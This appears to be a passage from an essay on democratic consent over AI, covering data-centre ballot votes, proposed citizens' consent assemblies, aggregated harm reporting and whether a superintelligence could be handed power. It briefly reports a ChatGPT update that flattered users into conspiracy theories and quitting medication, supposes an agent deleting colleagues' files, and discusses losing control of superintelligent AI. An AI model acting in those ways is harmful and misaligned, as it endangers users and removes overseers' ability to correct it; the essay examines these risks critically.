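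That November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). They sided against data centres in 40 of them, by the count in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters worried about electricity bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds that they worried about pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

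A score of 40 to 1 overstates how uniform opposition is, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. In a national survey in early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area, 21 per cent supported one and 30 per cent were neutral. A Gallup poll that March, cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, found seven in ten opposed. The neutral answers may explain much of the gap, since 70 per cent of the Annenberg respondents who took a side were opposed.

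Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 per cent would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules. If the alternative came with mandatory safeguards, 38 per cent would ban it and 47 per cent would let it go ahead. A vote for or against a restriction can't show this difference.

Monterey Park's voters had a veto over the site and used it, but the veto belonged to the majority. Roughly one resident in six voted for the ban, which binds the landowner and everyone who wanted the jobs. The neighbours' power also stopped at the city limits. A developer can build in the next town, as Project Blue's tried to do, and if both towns draw on the same grid, residents of the first may still pay more for electricity. A statewide rule would prevent developers from moving to the next town. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers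 Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. But a moratorium would also overrule any Texan town that wanted a data centre.

None of these votes gave anyone a say over AI itself. Residents of Monterey Park can keep the building out and still lose their jobs to an AI system that runs in another state.

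### Assemblies that would consent for everyone

The data companies use to train AI has a similar problem, because one person's photographs often show other people. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing website consent notices with *consent assemblies*, in which a small group of citizens decides for the population.

Kyi and colleagues propose assemblies modelled on existing citizens' assemblies. A regulator or a company would request a decision, and a neutral body such as a data protection authority would run the assembly. Existing citizens' assemblies invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then choose 30 to 200 of those who volunteer by a lottery that matches the population's make-up. Kyi and colleagues would also balance members' attitudes to privacy and hold separate assemblies for some groups, such as people whom AI systems have treated badly.

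Members of a consent assembly would hear from companies and independent experts, then accept a use of data, accept it on conditions or reject it. Each decision would cover a purpose, such as improving websites, so that companies wouldn't each need their own assembly. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75 per cent of members support. They imagine one assembly that lets websites study how visitors use them but forbids using the data for advertising experiments, and another that refuses to let a start-up train a model on old photographs. Nobody has yet held a consent assembly.

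An assembly's decision would start as advice. Kyi and colleagues describe three ways it could gain legal force:

- Companies could adopt it as a code of conduct under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, with a body to monitor compliance.
- Regulators could use it to set default choices for websites.
- Legislators could add assembly decisions to the grounds on which the GDPR allows companies to process data.

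Individuals could opt out, which is the part of the proposal closest to consent. But this treats silence as agreement, and most people would probably never hear that an assembly had met. Opting out also does little for someone who appears in a friend's photograph. Kyi and colleagues accept that the scheme reduces individual autonomy and fits badly with the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific.

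The 75 per cent rule is also weaker than it looks. Suppose 70 per cent of the population would accept some use of their data after hearing the evidence. If members vote independently, an assembly of 30 would still reach the threshold about 28 per cent of the time, by the luck of the draw. After a refusal, the company may revise its proposal and go to a new assembly. Over four attempts, its chance of getting at least one yes would be

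1 − 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.73,

even if the revisions persuaded nobody. With 100 members, the chance on each attempt falls to about 16 per cent, so large assemblies and a limit on repeat requests would both help.

An assembly has a great advantage over a poll because its members have time to learn about what they are deciding. It can show what a cross-section of people would accept once they understood the question. That is good evidence for a regulator, but it is still only a prediction of what everyone else would accept.

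### Reporting harm after release

People often learn how an AI system affects them only once it is in use. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT endorse conspiracy theories and encourage users to stop taking their medication. Users complained online, and the company reversed the update about a week later.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this worked only because the fault was widespread and posts about it were popular. They propose a permanent system in which anyone an AI system affects can report a bad experience, an administrator looks for patterns in the reports, and certain patterns lead to action. They model it on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. For example, if a bank used AI to decide on loans, a non-profit could collect reports from rejected applicants. If the bank was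 turning down Black applicants with sound finances more often than others, no single applicant could tell, but the combined reports might show it.

Dai and colleagues present this as a way of evaluating AI. It could also work as a partial way of withdrawing consent, and unlike a company's terms of service, it is open to people who never used the AI. How much power it gives them depends on what triggers action. Each colleague would have a veto if the office worker's agent stopped deleting files as soon as one of them reported a loss, but the majority would decide if it took 501 reports. Who runs the reporting system also matters, because a company that collects complaints about its own product can decide that they don't amount to a pattern.

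A report also comes after the harm. A bank can reconsider a loan, and OpenAI could restore the previous version of ChatGPT. But if people lost control of a superintelligence, there might be nothing to restore and nobody able to restore it.

### Who could hand over decisions for everyone

In late November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to do so and thought that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting it govern society from letting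 it complete a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is useful for thinking about consent. A passenger who lets an AI system drive her car hands over a decision that is largely hers, and she can go back to driving tomorrow. Nobody owns a whole society's decisions in that way, so the staff of an AI company can't give them away. A national vote could at most settle the matter for one country. Even if every adult in the world voted and 90 per cent said yes, hundreds of millions of people would come under a government they had voted against.

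The polls that show Americans' caution also suggest that they would vote no. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want their government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. But a majority that wanted the opposite would have no better claim to decide for the rest.

People not yet born couldn't vote on whether to hand government over to a superintelligent AI. Locke held that no father can bind his children by an agreement, and a handover meant to last would bind everyone's children. One reply is that every generation binds the next. Nobody alive today agreed to the US Constitution when it was written, and the unborn haven't agreed to live under human governments either. If their lack of consent ruled out rule by a superintelligent AI, it would seem to rule out every lasting institution.

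As the reply shows, nobody can ask the unborn for consent. But later generations have amended the Constitution, whereas they might not be able to amend the decisions of a system that outwits them. People alive now could reduce that wrong by handing over only what their descendants could take back. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86 per cent of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A switch would give later generations a real choice only if they could use it without disaster. If their hospitals and food supply had come to depend on the system, they would be in the position of Hume's passenger, who could leave the ship only by jumping into the sea.
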